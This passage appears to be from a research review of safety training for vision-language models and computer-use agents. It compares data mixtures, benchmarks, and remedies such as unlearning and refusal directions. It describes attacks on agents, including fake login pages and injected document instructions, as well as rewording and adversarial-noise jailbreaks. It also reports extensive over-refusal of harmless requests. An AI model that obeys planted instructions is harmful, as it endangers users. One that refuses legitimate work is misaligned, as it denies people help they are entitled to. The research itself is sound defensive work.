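The hazard examples start as ordinary tasks. The team kept each task's goal and success check but added a danger, such as a fake login page, a deceptive pop-up or malicious instructions in a document. A detector checked for unsafe actions after every step, because an agent could enter a password on a fake page and then close it, leaving no trace at the end. The score for an attempt $\tau$ is

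$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau)\,r_s(\tau)$$

Here $r_c$ measures task completion from 0 to 1, and $r_s$ is 1 only if the agent never triggered the hazard. An agent that stops at a fake login page without looking for the real one therefore gets no credit for safety alone. The team built 914 hazard tasks and kept the 460 attempts in which the agent recognized the danger and completed the task safely.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on different data mixtures for the same number of steps. OSWorld measures success on ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND uses instructions that sound innocent but lead to harm in a particular setting.

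| Training data | OSWorld, success | OS-BLIND, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 87.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 33.3% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 33.7% |

The 81 refusals, 3% of the dataset, accounted for most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR). Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals did not make the agent any safer and made it worse at ordinary tasks, so the hazard examples seem useful mainly for keeping it capable.

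A low attack success rate on OS-BLIND can't show whether the agent worked around the danger, refused the task or failed at it. OSWorld would reveal an agent that refused everything, but neither test measures how often an agent refuses tasks that only look risky.

The team then used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone. OSWorld success rose to 54.2%, and the ASR rose by only 2 points, to 35.7%. Safety fell much less than it did in LLaVA after harmless image training, though a longer run might do more damage.

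#### A released mixture with all three kinds of data

Microsoft's Fara1.5 models operate a web browser from screenshots and write each click or keystroke as a tool call. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes one SFT mixture that combines these actions with visual question answering (VQA) and safety data. Recorded web tasks make up 60.0% of the mixture, grounding 8.8%, VQA 4.9%, and safety and instruction-following examples together 0.1%.

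Some of the refusals in Fara1.5's training data pair an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, which teaches the model to decline impossible actions. These are closer to NVIDIA's examples of abstaining than to refusals of harmful requests. The other refusals are for harmful tasks, which a language model wrote as variations on the WebTailBench-Refusals test set. After training, all three Fara1.5 models refused all 111 tasks in that benchmark, but this is weak evidence that they would refuse new kinds of harm, because the training examples were based on the same tasks.

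The 0.1% also understates how much of the training concerns safe behavior. Many of the recorded web tasks teach the agent to stop before an irreversible step, such as paying for a hotel room, unless the user has already approved it. The team discarded any recording that included such a step without permission.

Awadallah and colleagues tried different proportions and chose those that gave the best performance on web tasks without weakening grounding or VQA. Safety was not a criterion, and they don't report how refusals changed with the proportions.

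### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies VQA, function-calling and image safety data together to measure the effect on safety. Shayegani and colleagues vary the form of the safety data, but the outputs are locations rather than tool calls. Kang and colleagues vary safety data for actions but not VQA data. NVIDIA describes safety and tool-use data separately in *Nemotron 3 Super*, and that model handles only text.

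A suitable experiment would train copies of one VLM on 12 data mixtures. Each mixture would combine a small or large amount of VQA data, a small or large amount of function-calling data, and one of three safety sets: an empty set, a set containing only written answers to requests with images, or a set with the same number of examples divided between written answers and tool-use tasks. The two nonempty sets would need the same balance of refusals and helpful responses, and every run should have the same number of updates. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

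The researchers would then pose the same harmful requests with images as questions, grounding tasks and tool-use tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. To find out whether function-calling data weakens the safety data, they could calculate

$$I = (A_{\text{large, safety}} - A_{\text{large, none}}) - (A_{\text{small, safety}} - A_{\text{small, none}})$$

where $A$ is the ASR on harmful tool-use tasks, the first label gives the amount of function-calling data, and the second shows whether the mixture includes safety data. Suppose safety data lowers the ASR from 80% to 20% with a small amount of function-calling data, but only from 90% to 60% with a large amount. Then $I$ is 30 percentage points, meaning that the extra function-calling data halved the benefit. The researchers would also need to count explicit refusals and test ordinary tool use, because a model with little practice may fail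 at a harmful task simply by getting the call wrong.

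## Do the gains hold on images and requests unlike the training data?

Safety gains usually shrink on images and requests unlike the training data, and a model may keep some of the gains only by also refusing harmless requests. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B after mixed fine-tuning on VLGuard. The training cut the attack success rate (ASR) on VLGuard's test set from 64.3% to 0.2%. On requests from SPA-VL, which a different team built, the ASR fell only from 46.4% to 14.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

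Zong and colleagues built VLGuard's training and test sets together, so the two share image sources, harm categories and phrasing. A low ASR on that test set shows that the model learned to tell VLGuard's harmful examples from its harmless ones, but it may have done so without recognizing harm.

A model might pass a safety test while ignoring the image. Suppose a test pairs the request "How do I dive headfirst into shallow water?" with a photo of a pool that has a "Shallow water" sign. The request already reveals the danger, so a model could give the right warning from the text alone. If the request were "How do I do a good dive here?", the model would have to read the sign to give that warning.

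A model can also learn to refuse requests based on particular words. If most harmful requests in a training set begin with "Tell me" and most harmless ones with "Which," the model may refuse anything that begins with "Tell me." It would do well on a test set with the same pattern, but it would also refuse "Tell me what breed this dog is" and might answer a harmful request that begins with "Which."

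### When the text gives away the harm

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call the pool problem "visual safety information leakage." They define it with a safety judge $J$, which labels a request $T$ with or without its image $I$. The text leaks the harm when

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

The judge was Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3 Vision. In VLSafe, a set of malicious requests paired with unneeded photographs, it labeled 91.35% of the pairs unsafe, and 91.08% when given the text alone. The gap was also below one percentage point in three other test sets. A guard model that made little use of the pictures would produce the same figures, so the training experiment that followed is better evidence.

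For that experiment, the team built VLSBench, a test of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text doesn't reveal what the image shows. Language models and VLMs first wrote openly harmful requests about risky objects and scenes. GPT-4o then reworded each request to hide what the image showed, and the team discarded any that still revealed it. The images came from existing collections or an image generator. A response counts as safe if it refuses or gives a suitable warning.

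The team trained three models either on text-only safety data or on safety data with images.

| Model | Safety training | VLSafe, safe answers | VLSBench, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| | Text only | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| | With images | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | None | 50.0% | 8.7% |
| | Text only | 99.9% | 14.7% |
| | With images | 98.0% | 28.0% |
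| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| | Text only | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| | With images | 99.2% | 78.4% |

Text-only training did slightly better than training with images on VLSafe, but training with images did better for every model once the leak was removed. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, preference training on SPA-VL's image data did even better, reaching 27.0% with DPO and 35.5% with PPO.

Hu and colleagues conclude that image data is preferable for tests without the leak. The table supports this, but the advantage of image data varied greatly between base models. Text-only data achieved about a third of the image data's improvement in LLaVA-v1.5-13B and more than four-fifths of it in Qwen2-VL-7B. The newer model was evidently much better at applying what it had learned from text to images.

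Every pair in VLSBench is unsafe, so a model that became more cautious about everything would also score higher. Most of Qwen2-VL's safe answers were warnings, which rules out blanket refusal but not a habit of adding warnings to every answer. Without further training, a written safety instruction raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score on a 500-pair subset to 44.5%. Either the model could already notice more of these dangers than it acted on, or the instruction just made it warn more often.

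A later Qwen model was still less safe when the harm appeared only in the image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a pilot test in which Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% when only the picture did. The researchers then read 200 of the model's unsafe responses to requests with harmless wording. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but missed what it meant for safety. Better image recognition alone wouldn't fix the second kind of failure. In a hypothetical example, a model correctly describes a ladder leaning against a power line, then explains how to climb it.

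### When refusal depends on wording

Chen and colleagues found that one common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless requests in VLGuard's training data, while another word appeared only in harmful requests. GPT-4V wrote all of these requests, which probably explains the repeated wording.

The team then reworded test-set requests to keep their meaning but open with a word linked to the opposite label. The table shows the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. NPO and RMU are two forms of unlearning, the team's proposed remedy.

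| Training | Harmful requests, ASR | The same, reworded | Harmless requests refused | The same, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning, NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning, RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The effect was large in both directions. The figures for reworded harmful requests are somewhat inflated because the team tried three versions of each request and counted a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. Extra attempts also raised the original model's ASR. But with a single rewording, the mixed model still answered 24.7% of the harmful requests, and rewordings that avoided the biased opening had little effect. Masking the opening word also changed the probability of refusal in the expected direction.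 Together, these results are convincing evidence that the word itself influenced the model.

An automated attack that searched for disruptive text, without exploiting the dataset's wording patterns, raised the mixed model's attack success rate only to 5.5%. A developer who tested only with such an attack could therefore miss a weakness that simple rephrasing exposes.

#### Unlearning as a remedy

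Machine unlearning tries to remove a model's ability to produce certain content. Chen and colleagues chose it because it doesn't train the model to match requests with refusals, so the model has less opportunity to learn which words go with a refusal. RMU, for example, adds the following loss for unsafe data:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's hidden state for an unsafe example $x$, $v$ is a random vector, and $c$ sets its size. Training moves the hidden state toward the random vector, so the model loses the information needed to continue with a harmful answer. A second loss on harmless examples preserves ordinary skills. With RMU, accuracy on four VQA benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

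ASR was low after both RMU and NPO, but the two methods differed in how often the model refused rather than giving an irrelevant answer. After RMU, the model refused only 4.8% of the original harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. After NPO, which treats unsafe examples as answers to avoid, it refused 51.1% and gave irrelevant answers to 46.4%. Irrelevant answers keep the model from helping with a crime, but they don't help a user who needs a warning about shallow water.

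A simpler remedy would be to vary the wording of the training data or add contrast pairs like ContraSafe-VL's, in which the opening word can't reveal the right answer.

### Can text-only safety data protect image inputs?

Every image vector passes through the language model. If the language model has learned to avoid harmful answers, it might avoid them whatever form the input takes.

#### The case for text-only data

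Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this idea by unlearning with text alone. They updated only the language model, using a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,l_{\text{harm}} + l_{\text{refusal}} + l_{\text{normal}}$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, and the second makes refusals of the same requests more likely. The third keeps answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's.

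For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on the image attacks in Jailbreak in Pieces, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on a subset of JailbreakV. Unlearning with images from FigStep lowered the rates only to 28.5% and 21.0%, and took 14.7 hours instead of 2.2.

This comparison favors the text data, because FigStep contains only one style of attack. Supervised training on the more varied JailbreakV images reduced the ASR to 7.9% and 6.8%. The researchers conclude that covering many kinds of harm matters more than including images. JailbreakV is also one of the datasets in which Hu and colleagues found that the text reveals the harm. Jailbreak in Pieces is better evidence for transfer, since some of its requests refer to the harmful object only as something "in the image."

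The two teams report different results on whether textual unlearning harms a model's general abilities. Chakraborty and colleagues found that VQA accuracy barely changed, from 68.2% to 68.5%. When Hu and colleagues applied the method to the same model, the model produced repetitive text and scored zero on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills. The short answers in the VQA test may have hidden the problem, or Hu and colleagues may have used settings that were too strong. Ordinary supervised training on text did not cause this failure.

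In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) looked for a "refusal direction" in models' hidden states without training the models. They subtracted the average state for text requests that a model accepts from the average for those it refuses. They then tested whether moving the state for an image in this direction would make the model refuse.

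At first, the method caused many needless refusals. Images of every kind already pointed toward refusal, the reverse of the shift toward "safe" that Zou and colleagues had measured in LLaVA. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this with plain images in random colors, which have no meaningful content. They subtracted the average state for these images, $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, from the state $h$ for the real input, and calculated

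$$s = \max\left(0,\ \langle h - \mu_{\text{neutral}},\ \hat{d}\,\rangle\right)\hat{d}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If the corrected state points away from refusal, $s$ is zero and the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the method moves the state further toward refusal.

They asked five recent models to caption safe and unsafe images:

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused |
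|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

The same text-derived directions also raised refusals of harmful video requests, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5. The method barely changed the accuracy of four of the models on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but lowered Qwen3.5's from 50.8% to 38.2%.

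These results show that text and images share some of the internal signals that lead to refusal. Text-only safety data could strengthen those signals, but a correction applied while the model is running doesn't prove that training would have the same effect. Captioning is also a limited test, because a refusal isn't always the better response. For example, a photo editor may have a good reason to want a caption for a violent news picture.

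Transfer from image data to text seems easier. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a guard model on SafeAtlas-VL without any text-only examples. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, averaged 83.7% on four text-only tests, 1.2 points above the best guard model made for text. But its image examples also contained written requests and responses, so it had plenty of text to learn from.

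#### The case against relying on it

Combined harm is harder because the text alone may contain nothing to refuse. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, built the SIUO benchmark to test it. They wrote 167 cases themselves and selected another 102 from GPT-4o drafts. In one mild case, a user who has finished their exams wants to share the joy by singing, and the photo shows a library. Automatic safety filters for GPT-4V and Gemini rated about 95% of the benchmark's inputs as safe.

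Human raters judged the answers to the 167 handwritten cases. GPT-4V did best, with 53.3% safe answers, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 21.6%. Twelve of the 15 models scored below 50%. The score covers good manners and cultural sensitivity as well as physical danger, so a failure isn't always serious.

SIUO tested released models and did not compare text-only training with image training. But the researchers note that open models often had safety training only in their language component, and these models did worse than the leading closed ones. Ding and colleagues' multi-image experiment provides more direct evidence. Text-only training improved InternVL2.5-8B's SIUO score much less than training with images did.

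*CSR-Bench* (2026) reports that newer models also often miss risks that arise from the image and text together, and that their safety behavior often depends on an explicit cue in one or the other. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that when the user's goal is unclear, a model can guess wrongly and reason its way to an unsafe answer. It proposes that the model ask a question first, but reports finding no public dataset for training models to do this on ambiguous requests with images.

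Such data is hard to produce. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* describes building the AI-assisted part of SIUO from an initial set of 2,000 images. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions about them, but only 102 passed the checks. These were also easier than the handwritten cases. Gemini 1.5 answered 74.5% of them safely, compared with 52.1% of the handwritten ones.

Text-only data is therefore a sensible foundation, especially for recent models and for requests whose harm is clear from the wording. It can't replace examples in which the right answer changes with the image, because it contains no examples of that change.

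### Does safety survive degraded images?

People often upload grainy photographs and poor scans. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, tested whether random visual noise weakens safety, and built a dataset called RobustVLGuard to prevent it. It has three parts:

- 4,467 general examples, covering skills such as visual questions, math and reading text in images.
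- 1,000 image-text aligned safety examples from VLGuard, in which the request concerns the picture.
- 1,000 misaligned safety examples, which come from a text-only dataset. The team paired half of them with random, unrelated photographs and left the other half without images.

The misaligned examples teach the model to refuse a harmful request even when the image is unrelated. During training, the team added random noise of varying strength to images 70% of the time. They updated only the image encoder, using LoRA.

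The test used 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which tend to draw offensive text from a model. ASR here is the share of responses that an automatic classifier rated as toxic.

| Model and images | Original | After VLGuard | After RobustVLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, clean | 50.5% | 27.7% | 29.9% |
| InternVL2-8B, noisy | 57.2% | 39.9% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 57.7% | 50.3% | 43.6% |
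| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, noisy | 60.1% | 52.3% | 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, clean | 34.8% | 41.3% | 16.0% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, noisy | 44.1% | 43.7% | 16.5% |

RobustVLGuard's gains held up well under the noise, and so did most of VLGuard's gain in InternVL2, which shrank from 22.8 to 17.3 points. The change in the type of request seems to have mattered more than the noise. VLGuard nearly eliminated LLaVA's harmful answers on its own test set, but even with clean images it lowered LLaVA's toxic responses to these prompts by only 7.4 points, and it raised MiniGPT-4's.

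The two training sets differ in their safety examples, their general examples and their use of noise, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The misaligned examples may account for much of the gain. They came from text-only data and, like the test, pair text with an unrelated picture.

Training on random noise protected the model much less against noise designed to mislead it. Such noise raised the attack success rate (ASR) against InternVL2 trained on RobustVLGuard from 29.9% to 70.6%. Cleaning the images with a separate image-generating model before the VLM received them lowered the rate to about 33%. Developers may therefore need a defense outside the VLM against deliberate attacks, even if safety training is enough for poor-quality photographs.

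### Evidence from current models

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on a current model. Its benchmark has 195 everyday conversations in which the user means no harm but a danger develops over several turns. In one, the user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to use the same board for a cold tomato dish, without saying that it has been washed. The model should point out the risk of contamination at the right moment. A refusal or a generic warning counts as a failure.

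Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct handled only 2.9% of the conversations safely. Safety training changed this very little:

| Added safety training | Handled safely | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| VLGuard | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| MIS reasoning traces | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| SafeGRPO rewards | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| Reasoning traces from Lou and colleagues | 7.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best result is only about 15 conversations out of 195, compared with 6 for the original model. VLGuard trains a model to refuse harmful requests, so it isn't surprising that it didn't help users with good intentions. But SafeGRPO had raised a related model's score on jailbreak tests to 99 out of 100, which shows that a high score on such tests is weak evidence of how a model handles everyday dangers.

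Other current models did far better. Claude Opus 5.5 handled 92.7% of the conversations safely, GPT-6 Sol 92.5%, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B 42.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge and might have favored its own answers, but GPT-6 Sol's nearly equal score makes a large bias less likely. The differences between models may come from general ability as much as from safety data.

Replacing the images with written descriptions made 14 of the 16 models safer, one of them by 30.6 points. Many current models evidently still recognize a danger more easily in words than in a picture. Both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B stayed below 10% even with the descriptions, so poor vision explains little of their failure.

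| Study | Shift tested | Result | Model generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Text no longer reveals the harm | Image training beat text-only training by 7 to 13 points | 2023–2024: LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL |
| Chen and colleagues | Same requests with different opening words | ASR rose from 0.2% to 55.0%; needless refusals rose from 4.5% to 91.8% | 2023: LLaVA-v1.5 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Text-only training, attacks with images | ASR fell to between 1.6% and 7.5% | 2023–2024: LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 |
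| D'Incà and colleagues | Refusal directions from text, applied to images | Refusals of unsafe images rose by 25 to 68 points | 2025–2026: five models, including Qwen3.5 |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | Harm only from image and text together | At most 53.3% safe answers, without added training | 2023–2024: 15 models, including GPT-4V |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Random noise in images | ASR changed by −1.3 to +4.6 points after RobustVLGuard | 2023–2024: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-v1.5, InternVL2 |
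| Deng, Rong and colleagues | Everyday dangers over several turns | Safety training changed safe handling by −1.7 to +5.0 points | 2025: Qwen3-VL-8B |

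## What does safety data cost in needless refusals and lost skill?

Safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests and lower its accuracy on ordinary tasks. The increase in needless refusals is often much larger than the drop in accuracy, and standard VQA benchmarks barely detect it.

Suppose a VQA test has 1,000 questions, and 20 of them involve something that looks dangerous, such as a kitchen knife or a pill bottle. A model answers 700 correctly. Safety training then raises its refusal rate on those 20 questions from 10% to 70% and changes nothing else. The model refuses 12 more questions, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 68.8% at worst. On a test containing only such questions, its over-refusal rate would rise by 60 points.

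In *Safe in Its Own Words*, training the reasoning model R1-OneVision on VLGuard raised its average over-refusal rate on two tests from 33.4% to 85.2%, but its average score on five general benchmarks also rose, from 63.1 to 66.0. The whole gain came from VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. Many of those photographs don't show the answer, so a model that declines more often can score better. The average on the other four benchmarks fell by 1.1 points.

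A model can also lose a particular skill without its average score showing it. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 20,000 ContraSafe-VL examples, its score on the math benchmark MathVision fell from 55.2 to 49.8, while its score on everyday photographs rose slightly. Preference training on ContraSafe-VL then brought the math score back to 54.3, but preference training on SPA-VL lowered it to 47.0. Safety data doesn't always reduce skill, and training on the MIS reasoning traces even came with a small gain on general benchmarks.

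### Harmless requests that look dangerous

MOSSBench has three kinds of harmless request, with 100 of each. Li and colleagues call them exaggerated risk (an alarming but irrelevant object), negated harm (an image with a message against the harm it shows) and counterintuitive interpretation (a sinister but unlikely reading).

They tested 20 models in 2024, all long since replaced. Human raters counted the refusals, and the table shows some of the results.

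| Model | Exaggerated risk | Negated harm | Counterintuitive interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, website | 46% | 95% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus, developer interface | 4% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, developer interface | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, developer interface | 14% | 8% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% | 4% | 6% |

Claude 3 Opus refused far more often on its website, perhaps because of extra filters or instructions there, so a product's over-refusal doesn't all come from training data. A refusal rate of a few percent isn't clearly a fault, because for 9% of the requests, most of the five people who rated each one judged that it could not be answered without harmful content.

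To find out why models refused, Li and colleagues retried 30 refused requests on Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, first adding an accurate description of each image, then also explaining what the user wanted. For exaggerated risk, the description alone was often enough to stop the refusal. For the other two kinds, the models usually refused even with both. Better vision therefore won't be enough. The training data also needs helpful answers about images such as anti-violence posters, and VLGuard and HoliSafe lack such answers.

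### More caution or better judgment?

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognizing them or because it refuses everything more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. The separation $d'$ is higher when the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better. The threshold $c$ is lower when it refuses more of both.

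Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, measured both for two versions of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, trained with and without VLGuard. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. With a blank image attached, the results were:

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Separation $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
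|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without VLGuard | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| With VLGuard | 95.4% | 71.9% | 1.10 | −1.13 |

On this test, VLGuard made the model far more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests are hard by design, and because the images are blank, the test can't show whether VLGuard helped the model recognize harmful pictures.

Developers also need to attach images when they measure over-refusal. A blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusals of the harmless requests from 50.3% to 77.6%, but lowered the thinking version's from 50.8% to 27.8%. It clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of 22 model settings, so the effect is still common in recent models, even though the earlier test on openly harmful requests found only small changes in most of them.

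#### Changing the instructions

A developer can also move the threshold without any training. For *VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,187 image-text pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline pairs touch on a harmful subject without promoting harm, such as a historical photograph of a violent event with a question about when it took place. A model should answer them carefully but helpfully.

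The team gave two models an instruction that stressed either harmlessness or helpfulness:

| Model and instruction | Safe, refused | Borderline, refused | Unsafe, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

For Gemini 1.5, the helpful instruction prevented most of the needless refusals but let through many more unsafe requests. When the formulas are applied to its borderline and unsafe rates, the threshold changes greatly, from −0.8 to 0.6, and separation improves modestly, from 1.0 to 1.4. For Qwen, the helpful instruction made both kinds of error more common, and separation fell from 1.3 to 0.7.

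Gemini 1.5 is an old model, and its weights were the same under both instructions, so the result is an effect of the prompt and doesn't measure the side effects of safety training. Prompts can also cause more needless refusals than training does. In the visual grounding study, Shayegani and colleagues found that a safety prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on MOSSBench to 40.3%, well above the rate after fine-tuning.

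### Copying a teacher's caution

*Safe in Its Own Words* proposes that a model fine-tuned on answers from a stronger "teacher" model can inherit the teacher's caution, and that this is one cause of over-refusal. Training on teacher-written data moved the weights of the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT further from their original values and made its answers less probable under the original model.

The proposed remedy, self-guided safety alignment, uses the base model to generate its own training data. It calls the model three times for each harmful request. One hypothetical request pairs a photo of a locked bicycle with the question "How do I get this off before the owner comes back?"

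1. The model reasons about the request after a short safety instruction. It might compare types of lock and barely mention theft.
2. The model rewrites that reasoning to explain why the request is harmful and why it should decline.
3. The model writes a final answer based on the new reasoning. It might refuse, then suggest that an owner who has lost a key take proof of purchase to a bicycle shop.

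The model's ordinary answers to harmless requests go into the data without any guidance, so the researchers need to know in advance which requests are harmful. With the full method, which gives the guidance in separate calls, LLaVA-CoT had an attack success rate of 2.0% on FigStep, compared with 61.5% when the guidance was combined into one call.

The main comparison uses the same 4,055 inputs, paired with either self-written answers or teacher-written answers from Lou and colleagues. MSR-Align is another teacher-written dataset. ASR is the average attack success rate on two jailbreak tests, and general skill is the average score on the five benchmarks.

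| Model and training data | ASR | MMSafetyAware, over-refusal | MOSSBench, over-refusal | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, original | 58.1% | 45.1% | 16.3% | 61.5 |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 60.3 |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 73.9% | 45.3% | 58.0 |
| Lou and colleagues | 2.8% | 82.0% | 61.3% | 61.1 |
| Self-guided | 1.7% | 57.5% | 54.3% | 62.2 |
| R1-OneVision, original | 60.3% | 63.5% | 3.3% | 63.1 |
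| VLGuard | 0.2% | 93.5% | 76.8% | 66.0 |
| MSR-Align | 6.1% | 80.6% | 43.3% | 62.1 |
| Lou and colleagues | 1.3% | 82.9% | 56.0% | 58.2 |
| Self-guided | 2.6% | 69.2% | 48.3% | 62.6 |

Self-written answers reduced over-refusal for both models, with little change in attack success rate. But the biggest improvement was on MMSafetyAware, which tests whether the model can judge if a sentence is safe given an image (such as "Shoot!!" with a photo of a basketball game), not whether it helps the user. On MOSSBench, the self-guided LLaVA-CoT still refused more than half of the harmless requests, over three times as many as the original model. It refused 71.8% of the negated-harm requests, compared with 62.0% for the teacher-trained version and 17.0% for the original.

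Who wrote the answers can't fully explain the refusals, because teacher-written MSR-Align led to fewer MOSSBench refusals than the self-guided data, though with a higher attack success rate. The self-guided data also changed the helpful answers along with the refusals, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered more. The safety gain carried over only partly to BeaverTails-V, where LLaVA-CoT's rate of harmful answers fell from 61.8% to 30.0%.

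The small rise in LLaVA-CoT's general skill is probably noise. Every benchmark score is a multiple of 0.4, which suggests that each test had only 250 questions.

### "I can't see that" and "I won't do that"

When a user asks for the dose on a blurred medicine label, a model should reply, "I can't read the label." Replying "I can't give medical advice" would be a needless refusal. A search for the phrase "I can't" would count both replies the same way.

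Phrase lists used to detect refusals can count helpful answers as refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) notes that VLGuard's list includes "self-care" and "harm reduction," which can appear in useful advice. Over-refusal rates based on that list are therefore upper bounds.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, sorted refusals by whether they cited missing evidence, cited safety or gave no clear reason. They trained three VLMs on 10,000 examples, then asked 900 questions that the models couldn't answer from the accompanying images. The table shows total refusals, which are usually correct in this test. A mixed reply combines a refusal with an attempted answer, such as "I can't tell her age, but she's about 30."

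| Model | Original, refused | After SFT, refused | After DPO, refused | Mixed replies after SFT, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 30.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 17.7% |

SFT made the models decline far more often, but many still gave a guess along with the refusal. None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, and their scores on the college-level MMMU test showed no detectable change. Describing an image is an easy test, though. A model that says "I can't see that" too often would be more likely to fail on small print or a crowded scene, where the answer is visible but hard to find.

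Refusals that express uncertainty seem at least partly separable from refusals that cite safety. When Suresh and colleagues told the original models to refuse harmful requests, at most 2.4% of the replies to these harmless questions cited safety. Developers who report a single refusal rate can't tell whether their data taught a model to express uncertainty or to treat harmless questions as unsafe.

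### Comparing the remedies

The strongest evidence is for benign contrast examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and that fine-tuning links both the harmful and the harmless wording to refusal. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. In an invented example, "How do I copy my neighbor's key without her knowing?" becomes "How do I get my own key copied?" The new request gets a helpful answer.

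They tested this on text models whose earlier safety training had been weakened. The results for a version of Llama 3 were:

| Harmless data added to the refusals | Risky-sounding harmless requests refused | School math problems refused | SorryBench, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 16.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 ordinary examples | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

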